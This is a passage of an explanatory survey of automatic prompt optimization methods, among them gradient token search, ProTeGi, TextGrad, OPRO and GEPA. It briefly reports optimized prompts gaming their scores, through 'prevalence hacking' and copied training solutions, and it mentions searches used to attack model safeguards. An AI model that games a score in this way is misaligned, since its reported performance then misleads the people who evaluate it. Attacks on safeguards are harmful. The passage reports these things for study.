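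At a high temperature, the search has the same problem as soft prompts, because the blend may work well when none of its words would. A search that starts at a very low temperature has almost no smoothness to use. Searches therefore usually start at a high temperature and lower it gradually. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), which uses the relaxation to learn programs, found that cooling too quickly badly damaged the results. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) describes a "straight-through" version that gives the model the single top word and uses the blend only to compute the gradient. Like PEZ, this version measures the loss on real words and adjusts continuous values behind them, but with ten slots and a vocabulary of 50,000, it has half a million scores to adjust.

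### Why the result is an odd string of tokens

The best triggers that AutoPrompt found for RoBERTa on film reviews were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". The loss depends only on how probable the right answer is given the prompt, so it doesn't favour prompts that are grammatical or that a person would be likely to write. Most possible strings are gibberish, and a search that ignores grammar will usually end on one. "Understanding the final prompt" discusses why models respond to such strings.

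Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, express this with Bayes' rule. For an answer $a$ and a prompt $q$, the probability of the prompt given the answer is proportional to $P(a \mid q)\,P(q)$, so the quantity to minimize is

$$-\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(q).$$

An ordinary gradient search leaves out the second term. The effect showed up in attempts to recover questions from their answers using Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. When the answer was the racing driver Sebastian Vettel, a search without the second term returned a string that included "Plantae.VERSION roli Batman" and ended in "driver". Given this string, the model answered "Sebastian Vettel". Across 371 questions, such strings tended to make the model more confident of the answer than the real questions did.

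### Adding a reward for fluency

The obvious remedy is to put the missing term back. Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, minimized

$$-\lambda_{\text{task}} \log p(y \mid \text{prompt}, x) \;-\; \lambda_{\text{fluency}} \log p(\text{prompt}),$$

with the two weights adding up to 1. They projected onto real tokens after each step and added random noise, which shrank as the search went on, to get a variety of prompts.

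Perplexity measures how fluent a prompt is. A perplexity of 13 means that a language model found each token about as hard to predict as a choice among 13 equally likely options. On SST-2, a gibberish prompt with a perplexity above a million gave 87.6% accuracy. The fragment "Kubrick, "The Shining" had a perplexity of 13.1 and gave 87.5%. A reader can see that it concerns films, but it contains no instruction to judge whether a review is favourable.

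In these experiments, a fluency weight of 0.003 raised the average accuracy of ten-token prompts on all three tasks, including from 75.3% to 86.4% on Amazon product reviews. That weight was the best of five tried, which favours the fluent prompts somewhat. The typical prompt remained far from English. The average logarithm of perplexity on SST-2 fell from 13.8 to 9.9, which still corresponds to a perplexity of about 19,000. Wen and colleagues used the same weight in PEZ and saw practically no difference in accuracy on SST-2 with GPT-2 Large.

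A heavier penalty may produce text that is predictable but not readable. Patel and colleagues added a perplexity term to *RLPrompt* (2022), which learns from rewards instead of gradients with respect to the prompt. Accuracy on SST-2 fell from 81% to 71% with five-token prompts and from 78% to 69% with fifteen-token prompts. The sample fifteen-token prompt consisted mostly of "Site" and "Manager" repeated. Repetition is easy for a language model to predict, so it lowers perplexity.

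The starting text also affects how fluent the results are. Even with the fluency term, Nando Tezoh and colleagues' searches returned mostly gibberish when they started from random tokens. The results were much more fluent when the searches started from a question written by a second model, which the team had trained to work backwards from answers to questions. *The Safety Operator* (2026) uses a similar combination to find text that goes after a safety instruction. Its search starts from a human-written sentence and includes a term for how likely the text is, because an earlier, unconstrained search had produced strange tokens and too much punctuation.

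Nando Tezoh and colleagues got their most readable prompts without using the gradient. Their method starts from the question generated by the backwards model and makes small edits using words that are likely under a language model. It accepts or rejects each edit at random, with a higher chance of acceptance if the edit raises $P(a \mid q)\,P(q)$. For Roger Federer, it produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page".

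A language model judged this method's question the most plausible for 329 of the 371 answers. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the three gradient searches had started from random tokens. When the search with the fluency term was given the same starting advantage, it came close to this method on both fluency and confidence. Some of the sampled questions also failed. One, "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", led the model to answer "France" instead of naming the two alliances.

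### Letting the model propose likely words first

A fluency term penalizes strange words after they have entered the search. Das, Kamoi and colleagues (2024), in *GREATER*, keep most of them out from the beginning. Their search improves one position in the prompt at a time:

1. The model reads an example problem and the prompt up to that position, and lists the ten tokens it considers most likely to come next. It does this for five problems, and only tokens on all five lists become candidates.
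2. The model works through training problems with the current prompt and writes out its reasoning. A fixed phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer" then draws out the answer, so the search can read the probability of the correct one.
3. The search computes the gradient of the loss for each candidate token and keeps the three most promising.
4. It tests those three on the training problems, chooses the one with the lowest loss and moves to the next position.

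The second step matters because AutoPrompt's loss depends only on the word that fills the blank. When a model reasons before answering, the first word of its output may not show why it got a problem right. When Das and colleagues left out the reasoning on two tasks, accuracy clearly dropped. The gradient still treats the written reasoning as fixed, although a new word in the prompt could change that reasoning, so the tests in step 4 are still needed.

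The search was tested on two small models from 2024, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. On 21 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, Gemma averaged 76.6% with the prompts it found, 71.7% with a standard request to think step by step, and 72.9% with prompts from TextGrad, the best of the four methods based on model-written prompts. Llama averaged 68.7%, against 63.1% for the best competing method. With 100 test questions per task, these differences are unlikely to be noise. On school arithmetic, Gemma improved only from 88.6% to 89.4%, which is less than one standard error on 1,319 questions.

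In this comparison, the small models also had to write the criticism and rewrites for the competing methods, which they do poorly. Das and colleagues therefore tried prompts that much larger models had written. On five of the tasks, Llama averaged 71.6% with its own gradient-guided prompts and 62.8% with the best of the larger models' prompts. This comparison is not quite fair either, because the larger models' prompts came from earlier papers and not from new searches run for Llama.

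The prompts are far easier to read than AutoPrompt's triggers. One tells the model to "Use formal notation", another to use a causal diagram, and a third suggests an Excel formula for working out dates. They still contain errors such as "Use parentheses and and the step wise order". The prompt for judging sentences about sport tells the model to imagine being a journalist who has covered ice hockey. That instruction is readable, but most people wouldn't think to write it.

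### What the method needs and when it is useful

Besides white-box access, all these searches need more memory than ordinary use of the model, because the backward pass requires intermediate results from every layer. They also need a differentiable loss, such as one based on the probability of a correct label. This rules out a word count, a check for valid JSON or a person's rating. It also rules out a judge model's score for a finished answer, because the task model produces that answer by selecting one word at a time, and derivatives cannot be computed through those selections.

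Researchers moved on to other methods partly because they lacked access. According to *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026), they also wanted prompts that were explicit instructions in natural language.

Gradients are still a reasonable choice for developers who run a small open model, have labelled examples with short answers, and cannot or would rather not send data to a larger model. *GREATERPROMPT* (2025), an open-source toolkit with a web interface for non-programmers, supports both smaller and larger models. People still use soft prompts where nobody needs to read them, and Kongsomjit and colleagues mention drug discovery as a recent example. Researchers use token searches to study the knowledge stored in models, as Shin and colleagues did, and people have used related searches to attack models' safeguards.

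Gradient search would partly suit the online shop's task because every answer is one of four category names, so the probability of the right name gives a smooth loss. But the shop would have to run an open model itself, and the search might return a string of tokens in which its staff couldn't find the refund rule.

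## Search guided by written criticism

When a task model gives no derivatives, a proposer model can suggest what to change, as in the online shop's search. These methods differ mainly in the evidence the proposer model receives.

### ProTeGi

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* introduced ProTeGi, short for Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients. The search keeps the four most promising prompts, called the beam, and repeats these steps for six rounds:

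1. The task model runs each prompt in the beam on 64 training examples, and the search collects the errors.
2. The proposer model sees a prompt with four of its errors and gives four reasons why the prompt could have caused them. These reasons are the textual gradients.
3. For each reason, the proposer model sees the prompt, the errors and the reason, and writes an improved prompt.
4. The proposer model paraphrases each improved prompt twice, using the same request as APE. Four errors therefore lead to twelve new prompts. The search keeps eight at random for each prompt in the beam.
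5. The task model tests these candidates on training examples, and the best four form the next beam.

With a full beam, step 5 has 32 candidates to compare. Like APE, ProTeGi spends fewer rollouts on the weak ones, but it does so with a bandit rule, named after gambling machines with unknown payouts. The rule next tests the candidate with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}},$$

where $Q$ is the candidate's average score so far, $N$ is the number of examples it has run on, $t$ counts the rounds of testing and $c$ was set to 2. Suppose each round uses one example and $t$ is 100. A candidate that averages 0.80 over 40 examples has a value of 1.48, and one that averages 0.70 over 10 examples has a value of 2.06. The second goes next because its average is less certain. With 50 rollouts per candidate, this rule reached a score of 0.85 on one task, and equal testing reached 0.77.

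Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi with the early 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on four yes-or-no tasks: detecting hate speech, false political statements, sarcasm in Arabic, and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). On average, the final prompts scored 15.3% above the seed and 3.9% above a search that only paraphrased. In a further test with 12 runs per task and few rollouts per candidate, ProTeGi beat paraphrasing by 0.81 to 0.76 on jailbreaks but by only 0.01 or 0.02 on the other three tasks. Much of the gain over the seed may therefore come from trying many prompts and keeping the best. Scores peaked after about three rounds.

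### From an error to a new instruction

The political task shows how a single error can change a prompt. The seed prompt was an instruction to decide whether a statement was a lie, with "Yes" for a lie and "No" otherwise. One training example was a Texas senator's claim that small businesses were closing in record numbers. The correct label was "Yes", but the task model answered "No".

The proposer model criticized the prompt for ignoring the speaker's "potential biases or agenda". This is a plausible guess, but nothing in the error shows that the task model failed to account for the senator's motives. It may simply have lacked information about how many businesses had closed.

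The rewritten prompt began "Determine if the statement is true (Yes) or false (No)" and told the task model to consider the context, the sources referenced and the speaker's potential biases. Only the mention of biases came from the criticism. The proposer model added the sources and also swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No", so a task model that followed the prompt perfectly would get every label wrong.

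Pryzant and colleagues also let the model decide how large each edit should be. In one jailbreak search, the error was on a request for information about child grooming, and the rewritten prompt asked whether a message was about child grooming, which is a different task. Scoring would very probably eliminate this candidate, but not an unwanted addition that left the score unchanged or raised it.

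### TextGrad

ProTeGi uses criticism to revise one prompt for one model call. Many products use several calls in a row, for example one to write a search query, one to summarize the results and one to answer the user. If the answer is wrong, the cause may be the search query, two calls earlier. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by passing criticism of the answer back through the earlier calls.

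In their simplest example, one call answers a question and a second call evaluates the answer. The search then makes three more:

1. A model reads the answer and the evaluation, and explains how to improve the answer.
2. A model reads the prompt, the question, the answer and that explanation, and explains how to improve the prompt.
3. A model rewrites the prompt accordingly.

This imitates the chain rule of calculus. If a loss $L$ depends on an answer $a$, and the answer depends on a prompt $p$, then

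$$\frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{dL}{da}\cdot\frac{da}{dp}.$$

In TextGrad, the first criticism stands for $dL/da$, and the second stands for the whole product. Neither is a number, and no theorem guarantees that the second follows from the first. In a larger system, the search works back through every call, and if several calls use the same piece of text, it joins their criticisms. A system with $n$ connections needs up to $n$ extra model calls for each round of criticism.

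In TextGrad, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had GPT-4o criticize prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5 over 12 rounds, with three examples in each. They accepted a new prompt only if it did better on the validation set. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on counting objects and from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. DSPy, which added as many as eight worked demonstrations instead of rewriting the instruction, reached 84.9% on counting and the same 81.1% on GSM8K. The two methods also tied on a word-sorting task, at 79.8%. Unlike TextGrad's prompts, DSPy's included demonstrations, which lengthen every later call.

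Passing criticism back through a long chain of model calls works less well. *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes two ways it fails. The criticism can grow at every step until the useful part is hard to find or the text no longer fits in the model's input. If the system shortens the criticism on the way, the earliest calls may receive only generic advice. Both problems can appear in systems of 10 to 20 calls. *TextResNet* (2026) tested chains of 5, 10, 15 and 20 calls and found that TextGrad's results fell quickly as the chain grew. Summarizing the criticism made results worse in the longest chains. Both papers propose replacements for TextGrad, so the researchers had a reason to look for its weak points.

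### OPRO

OPRO, described in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), uses no written criticism. It shows the proposer model the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, ordered from worst to best, followed by three solved examples and a request for a new prompt that "has a score as high as possible". The model has to infer what the better prompts have in common. Each round produces eight candidates, and the search runs for 200 rounds by default.

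One search on GSM8K, with Google's PaLM 2 as the task model, started from "Let's solve the problem" and found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." This prompt got 80.2% right on the test set, compared with 71.8% for the well-known "Let's think step by step." The search scored each candidate on about 260 problems, so 200 rounds of eight candidates could take more than 400,000 rollouts.

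Removing the scores from the list made the searches worse, and so did removing the solved examples. Yang and colleagues also asked for 50 prompts at once, without any history, and none of them beat the seed. The ordinary search had found a prompt with 76.3% test accuracy by its fifth round, after about 40 candidates, so the history was useful, at least for that model. The task model was sensitive to wording in ways that would be hard to infer from any history. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%, although it combines "Let's solve the problem together", which scored 60.5%, with the prompt that scored 71.8%.

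They also tried replacing the random examples with ones the task model had got wrong. The results were similar, and they concluded that the errors alone gave the proposer model too little information about their causes.

### PE2

Ye and colleagues thought the proposer model needed better instructions. Their method, PE2, explains the job in detail, shows exactly where the prompt sits relative to the input, and gives the model questions to answer about each error, such as whether the prompt describes the task correctly and whether it needs editing at all. On MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, PE2's prompt scored 92.3%, while ProTeGi and repeated paraphrasing both scored 88.5%. On GSM8K, the three methods were within 1.3 points of one another. PE2 also raised the F1 score of a company's working prompt, written by experienced engineers, by 8%.

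| Method | What the proposer model receives |
|---|---|
| APE's paraphrasing step | One prompt |
| ProTeGi | One prompt, some of its errors and one suggested reason for them |
| TextGrad | One prompt, the exchanges that used it, criticism worked back from the result, and optionally earlier versions |
| OPRO | The 20 best prompts with their scores, and three solved examples |
| PE2 | One prompt, a batch of errors, the layout of prompt and input, and questions to work through |

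More guidance did not stop the proposer model from inventing things. One task was addition in base 8, where 5 + 6 is written 13, but the seed prompt did not mention the base. PE2's proposer model invented a rule to add the numbers normally, then add 2 if both are below 50 and 22 otherwise. This rule gives the right answers for 5 + 6 and 75 + 7, but gives 5 for 1 + 2. Prompts with such false rules averaged 37% on the test set. They scored higher than a prompt that correctly told the task model to add in base 8, which got 17%, and 28% after PE2 had improved it. In a base-9 search, the proposer model still wrote that the labels were wrong, although its instructions described them as "absolutely correct".

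### Do criticisms behave like gradients?

In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether ProTeGi's criticisms need to be based on real errors. They flipped the task model's recorded answers and had GPT-4 explain the supposed mistakes. The searches did about as well as with real errors on three of four tasks, and slightly worse on the fourth. This suggests that criticism doesn't work like a gradient, because a gradient computed from wrong answers trains a model to give wrong answers. GPT-4 also tended to give the same explanations whatever errors it saw, which suggests that they came from its prior assumptions about the task. Paraphrasing often did as well as criticism when the searches had the same seeds and number of candidates.

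Those experiments used models from 2023. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues ran a larger set in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model. They used graduate-level science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and Web of Lies, puzzles about who is telling the truth. Each search made ten rewrites, using three training questions at a time. Most of the experiments accepted every rewrite without a check, and they ran each of these searches 30 times. In the others, the search generated three candidates and kept the best only if it beat the current prompt on a validation set. These searches cost more, so they ran each only five times.

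They changed one part of the method at a time:

- **Wrong answers.** They gave the proposer model incorrect answers to the training questions. None of twelve comparisons showed a significant drop in test accuracy.
- **No answers.** Leaving the answers out clearly hurt only on Web of Lies, and only in the searches without validation.
- **One step.** They replaced the chain of criticisms with a single request for a better prompt. The chain did better on Web of Lies without validation ($p = 0.0037$), and no other difference was significant.
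- **No examples.** They asked for a better prompt without showing any questions. This beat the seed on the science and arithmetic questions, but criticism based on examples did better still on arithmetic. Plain paraphrasing did not help on any task.
- **More training.** They continued for 100 rewrites on the same 30 questions. Accuracy on those questions stayed about where it had been after ten, whereas gradient training would normally keep raising it. Nor did the prompts learn consistently wrong answers.

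The lack of a significant drop doesn't show that there was no drop. The searches without validation had 30 runs per setting, which gave each comparison of right and wrong answers a 79% chance of detecting a large drop (0.8 standard deviations). The searches with validation had five runs, which gave a 12% chance, so they show very little on this point. All the results also come from one model and one implementation. Still, wrong answers would probably have made a true gradient method much worse, and a drop that large should have been detectable in the unvalidated searches.

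Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the rewrites mostly add general advice, such as to reason step by step, follow the format or keep the answer within the length limit. The rewrites rarely add anything learned from a particular question. A proposer model can give this kind of advice after seeing the questions and the task model's attempts, even if the supposedly correct answers are wrong.

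They also traced the origin of one very successful Web of Lies prompt. In this experiment, a judge model evaluated the task model's answers without having the correct ones. After the task model answered "unknown" to a whole batch of puzzles, the judge wrongly stated that one of them had a definite solution. In the written criticism, this became a claim that the puzzles always have definite answers, and the new prompt included an instruction never to give up. The claim is false, but it raised the score because "unknown" is seldom correct and the task model used it too often. They call this prevalence hacking. Searches that used the correct answers usually produced softer advice, which was more accurate but scored lower.

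Validation helped in this setting mainly by letting the search try more candidates. Writing five candidates and keeping the best clearly beat accepting every rewrite ($p = 0.0014$), but checking a single candidate did not ($p = 0.44$).

### The case for the metaphor

Some supporters of these methods do not take the word "gradient" literally. Yuksekgonul and colleagues called it a metaphor from the start. In *Feedback Descent*, published a month before Melcer and colleagues' paper, Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) wrote that criticism is "not a literal gradient" but a rough cue about direction. Criticism can show what to change in a prompt, whereas scores only show which prompt is better. They prove that, under idealized assumptions, a search with such cues avoids the exponential slowdown that occurs in score-only searches as the number of things to adjust grows. They offer the proof as motivation,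 not as a guarantee for real prompts.

Their own search keeps all past criticisms and uses them for each rewrite. It beat GEPA in four of eight comparisons and lost the other four. The largest differences were a gain of 7.7 points on checking claims against documents and a loss of 8.8 on a task about protecting private data. The method is competitive with GEPA, but GEPA also uses written criticism (see "Evolutionary search"), so the comparison can't show whether the content of the criticism matters.

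*STEVE* (2026) has more direct evidence on that question. One round of criticism based on failed examples raised accuracy considerably, while criticism based on correct answers lowered it sharply. This is compatible with the results on wrong answers, because a failed attempt shows real problems even when the solution attached to it is wrong, whereas a model that has to criticize a good answer must invent a fault. Repeated rounds on hard examples eventually made prompts worse, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Melcer and colleagues saw a plateau instead, so the effect of further rounds seems to depend on the task and the setup.

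The evidence suggests that criticism often helps a proposer model write better candidates, but there is no good reason to expect each rewrite to be an improvement or the chain rule to hold for textual gradients. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing a textual gradient as prescribing "a precise revision vector". A developer can test how much the criticism contributes by running the search again with shuffled answers, or by asking a model to improve the prompt without any examples.

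### Benefits and costs

These methods work through an API, accept any kind of score, and need few training examples. TextGrad's searches used at most 36, though they needed more examples to check the results. The final prompt is normally in plain language, and the saved criticisms give a possible reason for each change. That reason can be wrong even when the new prompt works, as the senator's claim and the truth-telling puzzles show.

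The proposer model has to be capable, and each criticism and each rewrite requires an extra model call, often with a long input. Pryzant and colleagues reported that a search could take more than an hour even with few rollouts per candidate. Results also vary a lot between runs, so comparing versions of a method reliably is expensive. Melcer and colleagues' experiments cost about $42,500 in model calls.

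Most of these methods let the proposer model rewrite the whole prompt to fix a few errors. *Modular Prompt Optimization* warns that this can remove important information and make it hard to tell which part of the prompt caused a failure, so its method criticizes and edits each section separately. TextGrad can also produce very long prompts that break output rules (see "Keeping the search within bounds").

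## Evolutionary search

After each round, the online shop's search kept one prompt and discarded the others, even if one of them had a better rule for recognizing technical faults. An evolutionary search keeps several prompts at once, so a prompt that is not the best overall can still pass on its good parts.

### Population, mutation, crossover and selection

The terms population, mutation and crossover come from genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection. A prompt's fitness is its score, and selection is the choice of which prompts become parents and which survive.

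*GAAPO* (Sécheresse, Guilbert-Ly and Villedieu de Torcy, 2025) uses eight kinds of mutation, including adding constraints, giving the model an expert role and shortening the text. Crossover is harder with text than with numbers. Joining the first half of one list of ten numbers to the second half of another always makes a valid list. *GAAPO* does the same with prompts, cutting each near its midpoint and joining the halves, which can put "your mission is to ascertain" directly before "and return only the label". Most other methods ask a language model to combine the two prompts.

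### EvoPrompt as a genetic algorithm

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, used GPT-3.5 for both crossover and mutation. Their genetic algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with ten prompts, some written by people and some by a model, and scores each on a validation set.
2. It picks two parents at random. If prompt $i$ has score $s_i$, its chance of selection is $s_i / \sum_j s_j$.
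3. The proposer model combines the parents and mutates the result.
4. After making ten new prompts this way, the search scores them and keeps the best ten of all twenty.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 ten times and returns the prompt with the highest score.

The formula in step 2 gives good prompts only a slightly higher chance of being chosen. If nine prompts score 70% and one scores 80%, the best has an 11.3% chance in each draw and each of the others has 9.9%. On a five-way film-review task, choosing parents with equal probability gave 48.7% and the formula gave 49.9%, a gap not much larger than the variation between runs. Nearly all the selection for better prompts happens in step 4.

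The poster for *Connecting Large Language Models with Evolutionary Algorithms Yields Powerful Prompt Optimizers* shows a complete crossover. The proposer model receives a two-step instruction, first to "Cross over the following prompts and generate a new prompt", and then to mutate the result and put the final version between two tags.

One parent prompt described the model as a categorizer whose mission was to "ascertain the sentiment of the provided text" as favourable or unfavourable. The other was an instruction to "Assign a sentiment label to the given sentence", choosing "negative" or "positive", and to return only the label. The crossover prompt began "Your mission is to ascertain the sentiment of the provided text" and then asked for one of the two labels. Mutation then changed the opening to "Determine the sentiment of the given sentence".

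The new prompt combines the task from one parent with the labels from the other, but it omits the rule to return only the label. If the scoring program accepts only a bare label, the new prompt may get a low score and be eliminated. If the program looks for the label anywhere in the answer, the search will do nothing to restore the rule.

Giving the proposer model more information may help here. The cost-aware search method *CAPO* (from 2025, not the 2026 method of the same name) includes a task description in its crossover request. In one example, according to the description, a program would extract the answer from between two markers, and the combined prompt kept the instruction to use them.

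### EvoPrompt as differential evolution

Guo and colleagues also adapted differential evolution, an algorithm for lists of numbers. For each member $x$ of the population, it picks two other members $b$ and $c$ at random and computes

$$y = a + F(b - c),$$

where $a$ is another member, in this version the best one so far, and $F$ sets the size of the step. It then builds a trial solution by taking some numbers from $x$ and the others from $y$, and replaces $x$ if the trial scores higher. While the population is spread out, the differences $b-c$ are large and the search takes large steps. The steps shrink as the members become more alike.

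With prompts, the proposer model does the equivalent of each operation in words. In Guo and colleagues' example, one prompt was an instruction to categorize a tweet and the other to carry out sentiment analysis for every sentence. The proposer model listed the differences, including "tweet" versus "sentence", and changed "tweet" to "review" and "Categorize" to "Analyze". It worked these changes into the best prompt so far, then crossed the result with the prompt being considered for replacement. The final prompt included the instruction to "analyze each review and identify if it is positive or negative".

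The arithmetic is only an analogy, as it is with textual gradients. The difference between "tweet" and "sentence" has no size or direction, and the model replaced "tweet" with a third word instead of moving from one towards the other. The method is useful because it keeps whatever two surviving prompts have in common, which has probably helped them survive. On Subj, where the task is to classify sentences as subjective or objective, keeping the shared parts gave 75.6%, compared with 69.9% when the model could change any part of the two prompts.

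### What EvoPrompt found in 2023

Guo and colleagues compared their prompts with hand-written ones on seven classification tasks, using Alpaca-7b, a small open model from 2023. Differential evolution raised accuracy from 49.8% to 75.6% on Subj and from 50.6% to 63.7% on TREC, the question-classification task. The hand-written prompt for Subj did about as well as guessing, since the task has only two labels. On the other five tasks, the gain was at most 7 points. Guo and colleagues also ran APE with populations of the same size, and it reached 64.2% on Subj and 58.7% on TREC.

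Differential evolution found prompts for GPT-3.5 that beat "Let's think step by step" by an average of 3.5 points on 22 hard tasks from BIG-Bench. The genetic algorithm's prompts beat it by 2.5 points. The 50 validation examples for each task came from its test set, which may have inflated these gains.

Some of the winning prompts make little sense as instructions. The best one for TREC, which scored 68.0%, tells the model to make its answers "understandable for non-native English speakers", although the task is to sort questions into six categories, not answer them. The model also received one example from each category, which probably helped a lot to keep its answers in the right form.

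Scoring ten prompts on 200 validation examples in each of ten rounds takes 20,000 rollouts, and scoring the initial population takes another 2,000. A larger population helped on Subj, but six prompts did about as well as ten on a text-simplification task.

### Promptbreeder

EvoPrompt uses the same mutation instruction throughout, so if that instruction tends to produce bland paraphrases, the search cannot improve it. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves the mutation instructions along with the prompts.

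Each of the 50 members of their population has a mutation-prompt $M$ and usually two task-prompts, which the model uses one after the other. To produce a new task-prompt $P'$ from an old one, the search joins $M$ and $P$ and sends them to the model:

$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P).$$

One mutation-prompt asks for the instruction again in other words and adds "DON'T use any of the words in the original instruction there's a good chap". The search can change mutation-prompts in the same way,

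$$M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M),$$

where $H$ is a fixed request to "summarize and improve the following instruction". It immediately uses $M'$ to rewrite the member's task-prompt. The search never scores a mutation-prompt directly, but one that produces bad task-prompts tends to disappear along with them.

The search selects members by tournament. It pairs them up, scores them on 100 random training questions, and overwrites the worse member of each pair with a mutated copy of the better one. It repeats this for 20 to 30 generations. Rescoring every member in each generation would take 100,000 to 150,000 evaluations.

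The search chooses at random among nine kinds of mutation. In one, the model writes a new hint about the problem without using the existing prompts. In another, it infers the instruction from a correct solution, as in the instruction-induction experiments. In a third, it continues a list of current prompts. Fernando and colleagues left the scores out of that list because, in early trials, the model failed to interpret them and copied existing entries. OPRO's searches, by contrast, had got worse without scores.

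In another variant, Fernando and colleagues listed the prompts from worst to best but told the model that they ran from best to worst. They did this because the model otherwise produced near copies of the last prompt in the list.

With PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, Promptbreeder evolved the prompt "SOLUTION", which scored 83.9% on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, compared with OPRO's 80.2%. On a hate-speech task, Promptbreeder found two long prompts that together scored 89%, while a one-line hand-written prompt scored 80%.

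Removing any of the parts that let the system change its own instructions nearly always made results worse. The most valuable part was the first step, in which the model rewrites the problem description in many ways to fill the population. This step also takes much less compute than 20 generations of evolution, and other search methods could easily use it.

### How GEPA works

EvoPrompt and most of Promptbreeder's mutations change prompts without using information about what went wrong. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, also keeps a population of prompts but bases each mutation on written criticism.

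GEPA can improve systems that make several model calls, each with its own prompt. One of the systems in their tests answers questions from Wikipedia. It searches for the user's question, summarizes what it finds, writes a second query to look for what is still missing, and then answers. A candidate in this case is the full set of prompts for the system. The search runs like this:

1. It scores the seed prompts on the validation set and puts them in the pool.
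2. It picks a parent from the pool and one of the parent's prompts to change, taking the prompts in turn.
3. It runs the whole system on three training examples and saves the trace, which is a record of every call's input, output and reasoning. The evaluator returns a score and, where possible, written feedback. For the Wikipedia system, the feedback lists the documents that it still had to find.
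4. The proposer model reads the chosen prompt, the traces and the feedback, and rewrites that one prompt.
5. The search runs the new version on the same three examples and discards it unless its average score is higher than the parent's.
6. If the new version passes, the search scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
7. When the rollouts run out, the search returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

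The request in step 4 includes an instruction for the proposer model to collect "niche and domain specific factual information" about the task, because the task model may not have it later. This makes the prompts long and detailed. The seed prompt for the second query was a single sentence naming the inputs and the output. The final prompt has several hundred words of advice, such as not to paraphrase the original question. If the summary covers a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the advice is to write a query about the region, for example "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

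Some of these details nearly copy the training data. A prompt for competition mathematics on GEPA's project page includes the complete solution to one problem, with its answer, 41/800. "Understanding the final prompt" discusses this and other ways that searches exploit the score.

The test in step 5 is unreliable, though a rewrite that fails it uses only six rollouts. Suppose the parent gets half of all examples right and the results of the two versions are independent. A rewrite that is no better than the parent then passes 34% of the time, and one that raises accuracy to 60% passes only 44% of the time. The test therefore accepts many useless changes and rejects many useful ones.

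A rewrite that passes takes many more rollouts. The Wikipedia question-answering task has 300 validation examples, so each accepted candidate takes 306 rollouts. The task's budget of 6,871 rollouts allowed at most 21 candidates besides the seed. Agrawal and colleagues note that most of the budget goes to validation, which only helps to choose among candidates, and suggest using smaller validation sets.

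### How GEPA chooses a parent

A search that always rewrites its best prompt can use all its attempts on failed rewrites if that prompt is hard to improve. GEPA instead finds the highest score that any candidate has achieved on each validation example. Only candidates with the highest score on at least one example can become parents. GEPA removes any of these that another candidate beats on some examples and at least matches on the rest. It then picks a parent from those left, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which each has the highest score.

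Suppose three prompts have these scores on three examples:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 2/3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0 |

A has the highest score on two examples and B on one. C has the best average, so the search would return it if the budget ran out now. But C doesn't have the highest score on any example, so it cannot become a parent. It can't become one later either, because the highest score on an example never goes down.

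The name "Pareto" is slightly misleading, because GEPA's rule is stricter than the usual one. A Pareto front normally includes every candidate that no other candidate matches or beats on all examples. C is on that front, because A is worse than C on the third example and B is worse on the first two. GEPA's rule favours specialists over good all-round prompts.

This problem arises only with graded scores. If every answer is either right or wrong, all prompts that get an example right tie for the top score on it. A prompt's chance of becoming a parent then rises with its number of right answers, much as in EvoPrompt's formula, and no prompt has a better chance than the most accurate one. With either kind of score, a prompt's top score on an example comes from a single rollout, so some prompts become parents by luck.

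Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA's rule on four of their six tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. It raised the average score by 12.4 points over the seed, compared with 6.1 points for always rewriting the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping a beam of four, as ProTeGi does.

GEPA also has an optional crossover called merge. It looks for two candidates that share an ancestor but in which different prompts have been improved, and builds a system from the improved version of each prompt. If the same prompt has changed in both, merge takes the version from the higher-scoring candidate. Merge copies whole prompts rather than having a model blend two texts, so it can't drop part of a sentence as EvoPrompt's crossover can.

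Merge raised the average score slightly, from 65.2 to 66.4, with GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial OpenAI model. With Qwen3 8B it lowered the average from 54.9 to 52.4, mainly because the score on one task fell by 10 points. Agrawal and colleagues think Merge should wait until the candidates have diverged enough. They left the timing for later work, and *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) addresses it.

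### GEPA compared with reinforcement learning

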